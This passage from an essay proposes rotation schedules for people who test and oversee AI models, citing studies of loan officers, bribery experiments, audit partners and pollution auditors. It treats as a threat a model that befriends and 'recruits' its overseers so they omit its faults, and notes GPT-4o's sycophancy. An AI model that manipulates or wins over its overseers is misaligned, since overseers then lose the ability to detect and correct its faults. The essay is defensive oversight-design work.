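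Most of these firms also borrowed from other banks, whose ratings appeared in a public register, so the researchers could tell when an officer rated a firm too favorably. During the first two years with a firm, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 by the end of the second year. At the end of the third year, when the officer expected to hand the firm over, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

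The officers had good reason to hide bad news. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms. But the damage to an officer's career was two to four times as great if a successor exposed the problem.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer makes a sound loan with probability *p*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *p*. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability *q*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. An officer who reports a bad loan reveals a poor decision but also an ability to spot trouble. The probability that this officer is skilled is (1 − *p*)*q* / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)), which is less than half whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

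With invented values of *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.6, reporting the loan lowers the bank's estimate of the probability that the officer is skilled from 50% to 27%. Staying silent is better for the officer if nobody finds out. But if a successor reports the loan, the officer seems to have made a poor decision and then missed the problem, and the estimate falls to about 14%.

The ratings improved in the third year even when the officer kept the firm, so the improvement came from expecting a successor. A computer-generated rating that officers couldn't influence showed no such pattern. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because their reputations were already secure.

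The officers may have been protecting only themselves, so none of this depends on affection. Someone who shaped a model's character or approved an earlier version would be in a similar position, because reporting a fault could expose their own mistake. A recruited overseer might worry less about their career, but would still know that a successor could find whatever they had left out. That would discourage omissions only if the successor had the records and the time to look.

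### Bribes between strangers

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), a working paper that led to a 2004 article, describes a test of the idea in a Bonn laboratory. Fifty-four people, mostly students, played firms or public officials for 30 rounds.

In each round, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and an official who accepted received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36 talers, and a manipulated one. The manipulated decision paid the firm 56 talers and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

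A computer randomly paired each firm with an official every round. Abbink compared the results with an earlier experiment in which pairs stayed together. With changing partners, the average offer was 1.65 talers and officials chose the manipulated decision in 14.3% of rounds. With fixed partners, the average offer was 2.93 talers and officials chose that decision in 43.3% of rounds.

Rotation reduced corruption partly because officials who had been offered a bribe were less likely to return the favour to a stranger. Bühren (*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, 2020) found the same in both countries. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, 2020) found that firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer.

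These effects are large given that Abbink's players were anonymous and communicated only through payments and decisions. But no employer could rotate staff every couple of minutes, as the experiment did. The rotation also worked mainly by removing the prospect of another bribe. A recruited overseer doesn't need payment, so the experiment is better evidence about staff who protect a model because it is useful to them than about staff who have grown fond of it.

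### Auditors and the fresh look

An audit partner is the senior accountant in charge of checking a company's accounts. Many countries limit how long one partner can work for the same client, partly so that someone new will look at the accounts.

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), by Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang, supports this. Chinese audit firms must tell the government what profits a company reported before the audit, so the researchers could see when auditors had corrected them. According to Accounting and Business (2018), auditors made corrections in 77% of cases in a departing partner's last year and 75% in a new partner's first year, compared with 66% in other years.

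CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, where Zhang works, attributes the increase in the last year to departing partners tidying up before a successor can find fault, and the increase in the first year to the successor's fresh look. Zhang also thinks rotation may matter more in China because personal connections are so important in business there. *Mandatory audit partner rotation and stock price crash risk* supports only the first explanation. It found that the risk of a sudden fall in a client's share price dropped in the departing partner's last year but not significantly in the successor's first.

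The American evidence is less encouraging. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms. The data include 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014, 62% of them mandatory. Their measures of audit quality included unusual accounting adjustments, later corrections to published accounts and faults found by inspectors. On average, quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and they found little sign that new partners brought a fresh look.

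This null result deserves weight because the sample was large enough to reveal quite small effects. The one exception was that companies announced corrections to earlier accounts more often in the two years after a rotation, perhaps because some new partners were finding old mistakes. A smaller study of 171 mandatory changes between 2003 and 2019, summarised by CFO Dive, also found no material improvement, and some evidence that serious misstatements were more likely just after a change.

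But American partners have to leave after five years, which Gipper and colleagues think may be short enough to prevent a decline. Because of that limit, their study can't show what happens after ten years, or after the fifteen that Connolly spent handling Bulger. American auditors also work under strict inspection and can face lawsuits, which may keep them careful whatever their relationship with the client.

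Disclosing how long a relationship has lasted may matter as much as its length. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) reports some evidence that audit quality rose after US rules made auditors disclose how long they had served a client, but no strong evidence that it rose more among those who had served longest.

How much a newcomer notices may also depend on where they come from. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, suggests that changing the whole audit firm can overcome habits that a new partner from the same firm would share. Likewise, a new AI overseer who already worked alongside the team might have learned the team's excuses for a model as well as the team's methods.

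These studies offer better evidence for the effect of expecting to be checked than for the effect of a fresh look. They provide almost no direct evidence on whether rotation weakens a personal bond, because they measured what people reported, not how they felt about the people they were checking.

### What rotation costs

The main drawback of rotation is lost expertise. Gipper and colleagues found that new partners spent more hours on an audit in their first year, while the client paid lower fees. For large clients, audit firms seem to have the new partner "shadow" the old one before the change. This extra work may be why rotation did so little harm, but it also makes rotation expensive.

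People may not bother to learn a job they will soon leave. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven, so two partners usually split the firm's nine years, and one gets a much shorter term than the other. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality among clients whose partner had the shorter term.

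People who are rotated may also stop trying towards the end of a posting. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian bank that moved its loan officers after about three years. The officers made one-year loans to farmers who kept no accounts, so a loan made late in a posting came due under a successor. Loans from an officer's last six months were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

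Bhowal and colleagues argue that both officers could shirk because the bank couldn't tell which of them was to blame. The outgoing officer had judged a farmer's honesty by talking to people, and nobody could check that judgement later. But past defaults were on record, and the same officers became less willing to lend to people who had defaulted. Rotation seems to have made them more careful about facts a successor could check and less careful about everything else.

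Overseers deal with both kinds of information. A successor can see from a log that a tester ignored a failed test, but not that the tester stopped following up vague suspicions in the last month. Some of OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, and they were right. An employer that rotates its testers should therefore ask them to write down such doubts.

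People also find ways around rotation rules. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) describes partners who appear to step aside voluntarily and later return, which could let them avoid the limit. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that Chinese partners were more likely to return to a client after the required two-year break if the client had recently faced larger corrections. A client unhappy with a strict auditor might well want the previous one back.

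### A new overseer, the same model

When a bank moves a loan officer, the borrower loses a familiar contact and has to start again with a new one. Rotating a model's overseers shortens each person's exposure to the model, but the possible recruiter stays in place and can be just as friendly and persuasive with the tenth overseer as with the first.

Rotation could even increase the number of recruits. Suppose a model wins over 1% of overseers in their first month and nobody after that. If one person holds a post for two years, the chance of a recruit is 1%. If a new person takes over every three months, eight people hold the post, and the chance of at least one recruit is almost 8%. Each recruit would have less time to do damage, though. But if people only become attached after a year, rotating them every three months would prevent recruitment altogether.

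Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In the four-week trial, participants decided within a week whether the model was more like a friend or a tool, but their sadness about parting from it kept growing. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a randomised trial, found that one session with a chatbot reduced people's distress about a breakup when measured a week later. This shows a lasting effect on mood, but it doesn't show that people became attached to the chatbot.

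A new tester who takes over has to learn what the model has done wrong, and the quickest way may be to ask the model. But the tester can't yet judge whether the model's account of its own failures is accurate. The previous tester's notes and the original logs would be safer sources.

An employer could also change the contact itself, by giving the model a different persona, clearing its memory, limiting sessions or varying tasks. The four-week trial tested some of these better than others:

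- **Persona.** Kirk and colleagues provide good evidence that a colder manner produces weaker ties. But each participant had the same version all month, so the trial can't show whether switching personas loosens a tie that has already formed. Some of GPT-4o's users experienced such a change as a bereavement.
- **Memory.** Clearing it has weak support, since memory made little difference in the trial.
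- **Session length.** The trial didn't compare long sessions with short ones, so a limit on hours is sensible but rests on judgement.
- **Tasks.** The stronger reliance that came with personal topics supports giving testers a mixture of work, though nobody in the trial switched between topics.

The timing of a break might also matter. People who felt more separation distress were more inclined to seek AI companionship later, and the link was stronger with relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this pattern could be self-reinforcing. The evidence is only correlational, but if they are right, varying a tester's work from the start would be better than waiting for signs of attachment.

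### Pairs and second reviewers

Many organisations require two people to approve an important decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. This seems safer because a corrupt person would need to win over an honest one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the rule with 192 people in a bribery game much like Abbink's. Some officials decided alone and others in pairs, where either member could block a corrupt deal.

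Officials deciding alone completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Two such officials deciding independently would both have agreed only about 6% of the time, but pairs completed 47% of deals when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. Pairs who disagreed could exchange messages for a minute, and Schikora found that arguments about profit tended to displace concern for others. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found more corruption in groups than among individuals, with participants in China and Germany.

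This is strong evidence against assuming that two people are safer than one, but the result depends on how they are paired. Both officials profited from the bribe, and they stayed together for all ten rounds. Two overseers who test the same model side by side, share a bonus for its success and discuss each case before deciding could have a similar problem. The situation is different if the second reviewer gains nothing from the release, is replaced for each case and records a verdict before talking to the first. The experiments didn't test that arrangement, so the argument for it is an inference from what went wrong in them.

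Using AI as the second reviewer carries a further risk. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When the teams had started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of cases, but this rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Two models with similar training could easily make the same mistake about a third model, and their agreement would make the human reviewer less likely to question their judgment.

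### Reports and colleagues outside the team

An experiment with real inspectors gives stronger support for changing who an inspector answers to. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. A randomly chosen auditor inspected each plant in the new system for a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

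According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring better people. The plants also reduced their pollution.

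The old system already required some rotation, since no audit firm could inspect the same plant more than three years in a row. That rule hadn't stopped false reporting by auditors whose clients chose and paid them. The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got every part at once. But it suggests that an AI tester should not depend for pay or promotion on the manager who wants to release the model, and that someone outside the team should repeat some of the tests.

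The value of ties to colleagues is harder to assess, because the main evidence for outside ties is the small comparison of Unification Church workshop guests. An employer could still set aside time for testers to discuss a model's faults with people who don't work on it, and change confidentiality rules that forbid such conversations. Breaking up a team all at once could also be disruptive. In the published version of their study, Gipper and colleagues found that the transition seemed more disruptive when several members of an audit team started with a new client together.

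### A schedule for one red-teamer

Suppose four red-teamers test a company's chatbot full time. Each spends six months on it and then six months on other work, and the company staggers the moves so that someone leaves about every six weeks. The table shows what each part of such a schedule is based on.

| Part of the schedule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Six months on the model, then six months away | Judgement. The bank and audit rules allowed three to seven years, with far less daily contact. |
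| The tester knows that a successor will repeat some of the tests | Good evidence from the loan officers, and some from auditors in China |
| Two weeks of overlap, using logs and notes | Audit firms do something similar for large clients, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Only one tester changes at a time | Some evidence from US audit teams |
| Someone outside the team repeats one test in five, chosen at random | Good evidence from Gujarat, but only as part of a package |
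| At most two days a week on personal or emotional conversations | The four-week trial supports limiting such topics, but the number of days is judgement |
| A weekly hour with colleagues who don't work on the model | Judgement, based on research on converts |

Six months may be too short for a tester with a rare skill, such as the only one who speaks a particular language. That person could stay longer if others repeated more of their tests with a translator. A company that could afford only one part of the schedule should probably choose the random repeat tests, which can reveal an unreported fault whether the first tester was loyal to the model, careless or mistaken.
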